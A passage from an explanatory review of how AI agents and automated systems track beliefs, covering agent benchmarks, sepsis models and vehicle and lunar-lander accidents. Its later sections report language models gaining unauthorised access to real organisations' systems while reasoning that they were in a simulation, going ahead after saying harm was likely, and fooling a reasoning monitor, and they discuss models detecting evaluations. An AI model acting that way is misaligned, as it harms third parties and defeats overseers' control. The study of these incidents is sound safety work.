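The length of the record does not explain the belief inertia. When the team kept only the last two turns, which included the crucial observation, 95% of the cases still showed it. Asking the agent questions also seems to be a sound way to measure its beliefs. In a separate check on 100 samples, the agent's answers matched what it wrote next in 96% of cases where its reasoning implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes". Comparing two outputs of one model would be poor evidence about the environment itself, but the team wanted to know what the agent believed.

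When the team added a description of the true state to the record, A became positive and the agents completed more of the tasks, so they could evidently do those tasks once they had the right information. But the team had selected all 100 cases because the agent ignored an observation, so these cases do not show how often agents update their beliefs correctly.

The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write down what it expected, compare that with what it observed, and write a new summary of its beliefs. The next table shows success rates on tasks in unfamiliar settings. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation of school science experiments.

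| Agent | Benchmark | Without the remedy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted only | ALFWorld | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| | ScienceWorld | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by imitation | ALFWorld | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| | ScienceWorld | 13.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement | ALFWorld | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| | ScienceWorld | 52.8% | 70.8% |

The remedy helped trained agents much more than prompted ones. DeepSeek's gain of 2.2 points on ALFWorld amounts to three of 134 tasks. Extra reasoning alone does not seem to explain the gain, since a version that reflected several times wrote more but succeeded on only 46.3% of tasks.

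It is less clear that comparing the result with a prediction is what helps. Wang, Leong and colleagues describe the estimate as a prediction made before the agent sees the result, but their formula for that step already includes the new observation, and they prompt the agent to give its expectation and observation together. The agent could therefore adjust its "expectation" to fit what it has just read.

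These benchmarks also make updating beliefs easier than it would be for a robot. The text descriptions are accurate, so an agent that believed every new message would do well. A robot whose detector reports "open" for one in five closed doors should sometimes keep believing that a door is closed despite an "open" reading.

### Rules that need evidence before use

Belief inertia concerns the present state of the environment, whereas *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies beliefs about how an environment behaves. Its system, also called EvoBelief, leaves the language model unchanged and stores what it learns in a separate program. One part of the program describes the current situation and starts afresh with each task. The other starts empty and keeps rules from one task to the next.

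Each rule begins as a hypothesis of the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

Each hypothesis has the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, it will observe Y." The program creates hypotheses when an outcome contradicts the agent's prediction, or when the agent needs a missing fact to choose its next action.

In the team's illustration, a laboratory agent has to make compound X. It expects X to be stable up to 120 °C, but a sample heated to 100 °C decomposes. The cause might be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel, so the program keeps all three hypotheses. Suppose the agent had heated the sample for an hour in a steel vessel. Two further trials could then separate the hypotheses:

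| Hypothesis | New batch, steel vessel, one hour at 70 °C: stays intact | Another batch in a later task at 90 °C: decomposes |
|---|---|---|
| Heating X above 80 °C decomposes it | No evidence, because the trial was too cool | Supported |
| Heating X for an hour decomposes it | Refuted | Already refuted |
| Heating X in steel decomposes it | Refuted | Already refuted |

Before an experiment, the program specifies which results would support or refute each hypothesis. If the required condition does not occur or the result is unclear, the trial counts neither for nor against the hypothesis.

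The observation that suggested a hypothesis cannot validate it. Nor is one batch that decomposes at 90 °C enough, since the hypothesis has to hold again in a later task with a different batch. In general, the program accepts a rule H only if its supporting evidence S covers enough separate episodes, objects and tests:

N<sub>episodes</sub>(S) ≥ τ<sub>episodes</sub>, N<sub>objects</sub>(S) ≥ τ<sub>objects</sub> and N<sub>tests</sub>(S) ≥ τ<sub>tests</sub>

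For rules that carry over between episodes (individual attempts at a task), the team required supporting results from at least two different objects in at least two episodes. At least one of those results had to come from a decision that the rule had not influenced. All readings from one experiment count as a single test, which prevents the double counting that makes a Bayes filter overconfident.

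Once accepted, the rule about X can guide other tasks. For example, the agent would analyse X by liquid chromatography instead of gas chromatography, which needs high temperatures. The program applies a rule only to cases that the rule's evidence covers, so it would not apply a rule learned from X to compound Z.

Counterexamples can lead the program to stop using a rule. If a batch survives 90 °C in nitrogen, the program might narrow the rule to heating in air and check whether the remaining evidence still meets the thresholds. If it does not, the program demotes the rule. It no longer acts on a demoted rule, but it keeps the rule's record and may restore the rule if it finds new support. If repeated counterexamples leave no supporting evidence, the program retires the rule.

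This procedure can miss errors in rules that forbid something, because the program does not start an experiment on a question that an accepted rule already answers. If a new supplier's X were stable at 90 °C, an agent that never heated X above 80 °C might not find out. A delivery robot that never tries the doors it believes are closed has the same problem.

### Household tasks with learned rules

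The main ALFWorld comparison tested EvoBelief on 134 tasks against a control agent that used the same language model and predicted outcomes the same way but had no learned rules. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no memory of earlier tasks, EvoBelief succeeded on 66.4% of tasks and the control on 42.5%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 16 to 31 percentage points. EvoBelief solved 34 tasks that the control failed, and the control solved two that EvoBelief failed.

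In one of those tasks, each agent was holding a mug it had to cool, but the fridge was across the kitchen. The control tried to cool the mug from where it stood, which did nothing, and it failed to finish the task in its 50 permitted decisions. EvoBelief had learned while cooling bread that cooling works only if the agent holds the object and stands at the open fridge, and had found support for this rule with a lettuce. It walked to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions.

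The team also checked the rules' predictions for the 1,115 decisions that rules changed across four versions of the experiment. The next observation fully confirmed the predicted effect in 907 of these. Another 199 were inconclusive, mostly because the agent reached a closed cupboard or similar container and could not see the predicted contents. The environment rejected the other nine actions. These checks test the beliefs more directly than the success rate does, although most of the rules concern simple matters such as opening, taking and putting down objects.

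Giving both agents a memory of earlier tasks narrowed the gap to 11 points with Haiku. With GPT-5.4 and memory, EvoBelief led WorldEvolver, another system that learns as it works, by 4.5 points, and the interval includes zero. Stored examples can evidently supply some of the same information as explicit rules.

Newer models leave less room for improvement. In *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model GLM-5.3 completed 93.3% of ALFWorld tasks using only the record of its current run.

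### Recovery after an unannounced change

To test outdated beliefs, Wang, Yuan and colleagues used MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent had 24 steps to open a locked door with one of three keys and pick up a box in the next room. The red key matched the door's color but never worked. The blue key worked for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, but the agent was not told about the switch.

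Two of the three versions had another hidden rule. In the "closed door" version, the agent could lift the box only after shutting the door behind it and emptying its hands. In the "two-stage" version, the key unlocked the door but didn't open it, and the agent had to try the door again with empty hands. Each figure in the table covers 60 episodes with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Version | Control, before and after the switch | WorldEvolver, before and after | EvoBelief, before and after |
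|---|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 48% and 50% | 20% and 27% | 83% and 78% |
| Closed door | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 62% and 95% |
| Two-stage door | 2% and 0% | 7% and 17% | 78% and 82% |

Any agent that learned the hidden rules should easily beat the control, because the control could not carry lessons between episodes and the team designed the harder versions to contradict what a language model would predict. The version with only the key switch is a fairer comparison. In the closed-door version, EvoBelief had spent many early episodes experimenting, and what it learned about the box still applied after the switch, so its higher success then does not mean that the change helped.

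In one run, EvoBelief's rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22 after the change, and the program withdrew it after the second failure. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and an experiment in episode 26 validated a rule about the green key. If the door changed every five episodes, an agent adapting at that pace would fail more than half the time.

EvoBelief also did well on new layouts, with a success rate of 69.6% in the two harder versions, compared with 1.3% for the control. When the team swapped the names of colours and rooms, its success rate was 80.8%, so it was not relying on the words "blue" and "green". But the episodes in a run share what the agent has learned, so 240 episodes from six runs provide less evidence than 240 independent trials.

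This experiment provides little evidence of how much outdated memories harm other systems. WorldEvolver stores past events and facts, and its records of the blue key became misleading after episode 20. Yet its success rate did not fall, because it had seldom succeeded before the switch. A clearer test would let an agent master the task, change the key, and then compare that agent with one whose memory was empty. If the experienced agent took longer to find the green key, its old memories would be a likely cause.

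### Finding laws that training could not supply

DiscoveryWorld, a set of simulated research problems, tests beliefs that an agent cannot recall from training. In Reactor Lab, a hidden law links a property of a crystal to the frequency that activates a reactor. The agent has to measure crystals, find the law and tune a new reactor to within 2 Hz.

In one case, EvoBelief derived the law f = 105.00t + 95.96, where f is the reactor's activation frequency in Hz and t is the crystal's temperature. For a crystal not used to derive the law, with t = 17.81, it predicted about 1,966 Hz, and the reactor activated at that frequency. Because each problem was one long episode, a single successful prediction was enough to validate a law.

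With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief solved 10 of 12 problems at the normal level and 7 of 12 at the harder level. Three other agents solved none. However, EvoBelief included code that fits equations to measurements, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of testing beliefs from the benefit of that code.

In five of the 24 problems, the agent had to work from radiation readings with random background noise. EvoBelief did not validate a law in any of these five, but it also avoided acting on a false one. It solved 17 of the other 19.

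In the second set of problems, the agent had to discover which soil nutrients let a seed grow. EvoBelief solved 9 of 12 problems at the normal level and 10 at the harder one, compared with 6 and 9 for the best other agents. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A language model also graded what each agent had learned. At the normal level, EvoBelief scored 75% and the others scored at most 17%.

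An earlier version had solved none of six plant problems, although it found the right rule in every one at the normal level. One cause was that the program dropped a correct rule when nothing grew, even though the agent could not see whether the soil contained a seed. The revised program counts a bare patch as a counterexample only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. Refuting a belief therefore depends on other beliefs. Similarly, a robot that finds a door shut has to decide whether the camera was wrong or somebody closed the door.

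### How much the validation rule contributes

EvoBelief's results do not show that requiring repeated evidence caused its success. Wang, Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the system in the two harder versions of MiniGrid and measured success over 240 episodes:

| Change to EvoBelief | Success after the change | Full system on the same layouts |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 0.4% | 79.2% |
| No learned rules in planning | 0.4% | 79.2% |
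| Rules learned, but plans based on them never carried out | 57.1% | 69.6% |
| Rules used after their first supporting result | 68.3% | 69.6% |

When the requirement for repeated evidence was dropped, there were only three fewer successes in 240 episodes, which the team calls a null result. Experiments mattered far more, partly because they moved the agent towards its goal. In one episode without rule-based plans, 12 of the agent's 14 decisions were experimental steps. These steps took it through the door and left it one action away from being able to lift the box.

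The requirement could help little in MiniGrid, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one success with the green key is good evidence that the key works. In a noisier environment, a false rule might have a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. Using rules after one test would then let through 10% of false rules, while requiring two independent tests would let through only 1%. Nobody has yet tested whether EvoBelief's requirement brings such a benefit.

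Two tests may also be too few. By the formula for failure-free testing, two successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 78%, with 95% confidence. Wang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that environments with random effects would need statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

Checking beliefs made more difference in a system called PoS. Luo and colleagues had a language model keep a written description of the current state and of what it still needed to learn or do. Before each change to this description was accepted, a checker looked for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for claims that the observations did not support. Removing this check lowered ALFWorld success from 88.8% to 73.9% with the model Qwen3.7-Plus, but by only about two points with Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3.

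The difference from EvoBelief may come from how the two systems record evidence. In PoS, a language model writes each update and can introduce mistakes for the checker to find, whereas in MiniGrid, EvoBelief uses ordinary program code to determine what counts as evidence for a rule. The PoS checker uses the same model as the agent, so it may make some of the same errors. On a set of software-fault diagnoses, the full PoS system used five times as many tokens as an agent that simply kept its record.

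PoS also checks for agents that keep acting without making progress. In diagnosis tasks, it counts any large enough change in the agent's confidence as progress, so an agent that grew steadily more certain of a wrong diagnosis would appear to be making progress.

### Telling an agent what it does not know

EvoBelief's rules describe how an environment behaves, but an agent also needs to track what it does not know about the present state. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a language model this information directly helps. They built the beliefs by hand for each benchmark so errors in learning them would not affect the result.

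In ALFWorld, the program starts by assigning equal probability to every place the game might put an object. If a mug could be in any of five cupboards, each has a probability of 20%. After the agent finds two empty, each of the other three has a probability of 33%. The agent can ask for these probabilities without using a step. The program is a Bayes filter with a perfect sensor, and it needs no allowance for change because only the agent moves the mug.

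The team tested three language models in three text-based worlds, with two styles of prompting. Combining these beliefs with a check on whether a proposed action was possible improved the agent's performance in every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where it already did well, but more in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a version that reported only what the agent had already seen helped less than one that also listed where an unseen object could still be, so memory alone did not explain the improvement.

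Kumar and colleagues then made some hiding places much more likely than others. With five places, their formula would give probabilities of about 50%, 21%, 13%, 9% and 7%. An agent that searched the most likely places first would find the object after two searches on average, compared with three if it searched in random order. In the experiment, agents that saw the probabilities succeeded sooner than agents that saw only a list of possible places, but both had similar success by the end.

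The program's beliefs were accurate because the team supplied the game's own rules for placing objects. In one task, Sonnet failed to find an egg because it did not look in the rubbish bin. With access to the program's beliefs, it learned that the egg could be in the bin and eventually found it there. The experiment shows that an agent can use accurate beliefs it was given, but does not show that it could have formed them itself.

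*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief state" to mean a summary of the agent's progress and selected past observations. The team says explicitly that this summary is not a probability estimate of the hidden state. Good task results from such a system do not measure how accurate its beliefs are.

### What simulated worlds leave out

A simulator lets researchers repeat the same situation with and without one component, and change a single fact at a chosen moment. In a real building, they could rarely be sure that nothing else had changed. They could also rarely question an agent between an action and its result, as the study of belief inertia did.

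The same control removes many of the difficulties that deployed systems face. Mugs in ALFWorld stay where the agent leaves them, and observations are accurate. A failed experiment in MiniGrid wastes a few steps, whereas one in a laboratory might destroy the only sample. EvoBelief's failures with noisy radiation readings suggest that such differences matter.

Researchers also choose changes that their own systems can represent. A hypothesis of the form "if C and A, then Y" can describe a new key, provided the program records which key the agent holds. If a door opened only when somebody in another room pressed a button, a program with no record of that room could not find the cause, however many trials it ran. The missing glass door caused the same problem for the Bayes filter.

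An agent may also recognise that its surroundings are simulated, and researchers have measured how accurate that belief is.

### Beliefs about being tested

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Some came from tests, including public benchmarks, and others from real use. The team asked language models to judge whether each one came from a test or from real use, and had people do the same for comparison.

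The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was meant to measure.

An AUROC of 0.83 means that the model would usually rank a test above a real conversation, but not that 83% of its conclusions are right. That share also depends on how common tests are. If the scores for tests and real conversations followed bell curves of equal width, the model could classify about 75% of each correctly. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were tests, it would then flag 750 of them as tests, along with 24,750 real conversations, so only 3% of the flagged conversations would be tests. At the human baseline, the figure would still be only 5%.

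Mistaking real use for a test could be dangerous if an agent then took risks that it believed had no consequences. The experiment does not measure how often agents make that mistake while working, because the team asked models to classify transcripts, and an agent that isn't asked may not consider the question. The result also depends on which transcripts were included, since a model might recognise a well-known benchmark from its format or from having seen it in training but fail to recognise a more realistic test.

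In a later study, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. They trained simple classifiers on the activity of 15 models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The separation improved with model size. These results are not directly comparable with the 0.83, because internal activity can contain information that the model does not use in its answers or actions.

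## Field studies and accident investigations

Experiments show which mistakes a system can make. To find out which ones it makes in service, researchers compare its past predictions with what later happened, and investigators reconstruct accidents from the system's logs. This evidence comes from the conditions that matter to users, but researchers and investigators cannot repeat an event with one factor changed, and they must establish what was true before they can judge what the system inferred.

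### Predictions checked against later records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, supplied a model that uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone outside the company published a large test of it.

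*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic, its developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the cases it caught.

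Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found one reason why a sepsis prediction model can look better than it is. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they tested Epic's model on about 77,000 patients in Michigan. When they used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above the others 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect a serious infection, so much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from records that reflected their suspicions.

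A model that works well at first can also get worse later. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* by training models on one stretch of historical data, leaving them unchanged, and testing them on later dates in the same record. They tested four types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and quality declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. Different models trained on the same data also got worse at different speeds, so engineers can't tell from the data alone how long a model will stay reliable.

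### Late answers and changed outcomes

Vela and colleagues could score every prediction immediately because the later data already existed, but a hospital has to wait for outcomes. If a hospital makes 1,000 predictions a day about which patients will die within 30 days, and a new laboratory machine makes the model unreliable on a Monday, the hospital will have made another 30,000 predictions before it can fully score Monday's.

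One response is to monitor the inputs, which are available immediately. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, tested such a monitor on the records of 143,049 patients in Toronto hospitals. Without needing outcome data, it detected shifts linked to patients' ages and backgrounds, the type of hospital, the route of admission and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor found a shift improved the model's predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. But monitoring inputs would not detect the effect of a new treatment that halved the death rate among patients whose test results looked the same as before.

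Predictions are also hard to check in the field because people act on them. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and doctors respond with treatment that prevents half of the cases. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will predict a lower risk for similar patients, and doctors may no longer give them early treatment.

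Hospitals can keep a model's influence on care from distorting the evidence by running the model without showing anyone its scores. That evidence covers only the period before the model influences care. Withholding some alerts at random would provide undistorted evidence later too, but would leave some patients without a warning that might have helped them.

Accident investigators usually know what was true, because somebody was hurt or something was destroyed, and they usually have logs of what the system inferred in the seconds before the accident.

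### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with no stable label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 70 km/h. The car hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had inferred in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

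| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
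| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the system predicted her path incorrectly. Each time her classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It relied instead on what objects of the new type usually do, and vehicles and bicycles in the next lane usually stay there. The correct label would not have been enough either, because the system did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

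The system had no check that compared her successive positions regardless of how it had labelled her. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 6 m in the four seconds after the first detection, and she was moving towards the car's lane throughout. An object that keeps getting closer to the car's path is a reason to slow down, even if the system can't identify it.

When the system finally detected the danger, it waited one second before responding because Uber had added a delay to prevent unnecessary emergency manoeuvres. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during computer control. The human operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

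Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history and no longer delayed braking. In a simulation of the same crash scenario, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself on a case it already knew, so the result shows only that the changes dealt with this sequence of events.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

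On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked too late, ran over her and stopped with her still underneath it.

The car inferred that it had been in a side collision, and its world model contained no person beneath or beside it. It was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a collision of that type, so it pulled over. It dragged the woman about 6 m, reaching 12 km/h, and she suffered serious injuries. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published these findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

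The plan to pull over was based on the assumption that a car can safely move after a side collision. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane creates a new danger. But the decision to move depended on what the system had inferred about the type of collision and the pedestrian's location, and both inferences were false. The system had lost accurate track of the pedestrian after the first car hit her, and it located the impact partly from its estimate of where she had been, so the two errors had a common source.

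The car had evidence against the second belief. According to Exponent, a camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. No rule required the car, before moving again, to account for a person it had been tracking moments earlier. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

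As in Tempe, the system stopped accounting for an object that it had failed to track. When a world model has no entry for a space, the space may be empty or the system may lack information about it. The Cruise car acted as if the space were empty. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month and changed how they respond after a collision.

### The Moon, 2023: a correct reading rejected

The Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft near the Moon's Atlas crater in April 2023. The mission, Hakuto-R, used software with rules written by engineers rather than machine learning, but the software still had to estimate the spacecraft's height above the ground and could not verify the estimate.

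As the lander approached the site, it passed over a cliff about 3 km high at the crater's rim, and the altitude sensor correctly measured a sudden increase in altitude. The reading differed from the onboard computer's own estimate by more than the software allowed, so a filter classified the sensor as faulty and rejected its readings from then on. The computer continued with its own estimate, which reached zero when the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly, as it would just above the surface, until it ran out of fuel and fell.

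ispace described this sequence in *ispace Announces Results of the HAKUTO-R Mission 1 Lunar Landing* (2023). The filter was there for a good reason, to let the lander survive a bad measurement. It worked much like the innovation tests that compare a prediction with a reading. Its hidden assumption was that the ground would not drop by kilometres within moments, so that a jump this large had to come from the sensor.

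That assumption might have been harmless at ispace's original landing site. The company changed the site after completing the critical design review in 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately reproduce the terrain on the new approach. Testing the software against a map of the actual route before launch could have exposed the error. During the descent, the lander also had no way to start using the sensor again, no matter how long its readings stayed consistent with one another.

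### Language models told that the internet was simulated

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tests their hacking skills in exercises where a model has to find information hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that some of these models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

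The three models involved reached different beliefs about their situation:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it had found was real, but in at least some runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 noticed early on that its next step would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then reasoned its way back to a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and so was the date.
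- An internal research model treated real systems as part of the exercise for most of its run. Later it concluded that its target was real and had no connection with the exercise, and it stopped.

All three started by assuming that they could reach nothing outside the exercise. This was reasonable at first, because they had been told so. Such exercises also often contain realistic details, so a convincing website is weak evidence of a connection to the real internet.

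Humans were responsible for most of the missing checks. Neither company had verified that internet access was blocked, nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened, and the prompt set no limits on where to look. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

These incidents are a poor basis for ranking the models, even though the newest was the one that stopped. Anthropic cautioned that they were isolated incidents and "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The models faced different exercises and different evidence, and two of them had only one run each.

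### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false beliefs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, says the company should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. The new analysis combined the logs with experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through a run, sometimes after changing what it had seen.

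Each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received was shown separately to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It had described 72% of what it received as part of the simulation and had not considered whether the rest was real.

The gap doesn't by itself prove faulty reasoning, because Mythos 5 had a premise that the copies lacked. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that the internet is simulated, then finds a sign that is twice as likely on the real internet. The odds of a simulation should fall only to 5,000 to 1, but after 14 such independent signs they would favour the real internet. Real signs would not be fully independent, since one elaborate simulator could produce them all, but Mythos 5 continued for more than 1,800 actions.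 If a model decides that each sign must be simulated because the internet is simulated, it counts its premise once in the starting odds and again with every sign. This is another kind of double counting, and more evidence cannot correct it.

Mythos 5's answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. When researchers interrupted the run soon after the model had settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers. This share later fell to nearly zero, although more signs that the situation was real had accumulated. It rose to about 40% after the software summarized the model's record of its work for the second time. When researchers described their question as a private note, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

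Changing Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation did not reliably change its behaviour. At one decision point, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, which raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from taking the original route. It is therefore unclear whether the belief steered its actions or was closer to a justification for a plan it would have followed anyway.

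Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, one tool that translates this activity into words produced a description suggesting the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

The internal research model had at least tested its premise. It compared certificates with known genuine ones and found that they matched. It also timed a reply, which seemed to arrive too fast for the real internet. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet, having judged 31% of the evidence to be real. A fresh copy of the model judged 66% to be real. When researchers replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

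The model's eventual stop also looks less reassuring, because a single run had made an unlikely outcome seem like its normal behaviour. Researchers restarted it many times from the moment when it recognised a real company's name, and let it continue for up to ten actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these reruns. It never stopped when they used an invented company's name instead, so the real name did make a difference.

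Opus 4.7's actions depended on whether it believed it had permission. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to continue. Adding a record confirming that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference to its actions. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which it engaged with the system from 69% to 23%, and a stronger note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 would have scored well on a test of only whether it could tell real from simulated, but that test would not have detected its mistaken belief that it was authorised.

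### Outside investigations

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that Mythos 5 had targeted real people unconnected to an AISI exercise after stating that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines how Mythos 5 arrived at this belief.

The researchers listed 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted how often models used them. In one, a model noticed that a programmer's project included instructions for an AI assistant and inferred that the programmer was an AI. A human who uses such an assistant would leave the same instructions, so this evidence should not have changed the odds. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. One would expect honest mistakes to support the opposite conclusion at least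 occasionally, but the researchers compiled the list themselves and might have been more alert to errors in one direction.

The team also edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and outside the exercise. With about four of these added, the model usually said, when asked, that going ahead would cause harm and was out of scope. But with all 16, it went ahead in every rerun the team observed. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. Five of the other six models tested also often went ahead in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people.

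All these reruns were simulated, so a model that said so was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded one newer model, GPT-6 Astra, because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be informative.

AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it ran the exercise that went wrong, and the two organisations discussed their findings as they worked. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with access to staff and to transcripts beyond those of the incidents. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR published a report on Anthropic in November 2026, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report concerns the company's research and is separate from this inquiry.

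### Opposite corrections

The lander and Mythos 5 both kept an old belief despite good evidence against it. Mythos 5 gave too much weight to a false statement in its instructions, and the lander gave too little to a true measurement. Making both systems more sceptical of the information they receive could therefore have helped Mythos 5 but made the lander worse.

Designers also cannot have a system always trust its newest observation. The Uber car did this each time it accepted a new label for an object and dropped the object's history, when it needed to give earlier observations more weight. A lander that accepted every jump in measured altitude would have no protection against a faulty sensor.

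The right balance depends on how likely each explanation is. Suppose the engineers think a sensor fault will cause a 3 km jump on one landing in 1,000, and terrain on one in 10,000. When a jump occurs, a fault is ten times as likely as terrain to be the cause, so rejecting the reading is correct. But if the engineers know that the route crosses a 3 km cliff, the same reading almost certainly comes from the ground. The map would be different in the two cases, but the filter's arithmetic could be the same.

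How long the new reading lasts should also count as evidence. Suppose half of all such faults clear each second. If the new altitude persists for ten seconds, with readings that fit the lander's motion, only about one fault in 1,000 would have lasted that long. Odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a fault then become about 100 to 1 against it, even without a map. Rejecting the reading at first can therefore be right, but a filter that never re-evaluates it will be wrong whenever the change was real. Permanent faults would weaken this argument, so the engineers would need to know how common they are.

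A better threshold alone would not have prevented Mythos 5's error, because the model misread the evidence before weighing it. A more promising remedy is to have something else judge the evidence without seeing the model's conclusion, as the fresh copies did. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may lack this independence. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the incidents. They caught the others but missed the one involving Mythos 5, a common-mode failure in which the monitors read the model's reasoning and adopted its false belief that the environment was simulated.

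The Cruise car needed a rule for missing information, such as staying stopped until it could account for everyone it had recently tracked nearby. Changing how much it relied on a reading would not have been enough, because its tracker had inferred nothing about the woman.

### How often such errors happen

Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often similar systems are right. The lander's filter might reject a hundred bad readings for every good one it rejects. When Cruise recalled its cars, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate relied on assumptions about traffic because a rate can't be calculated from one accident.

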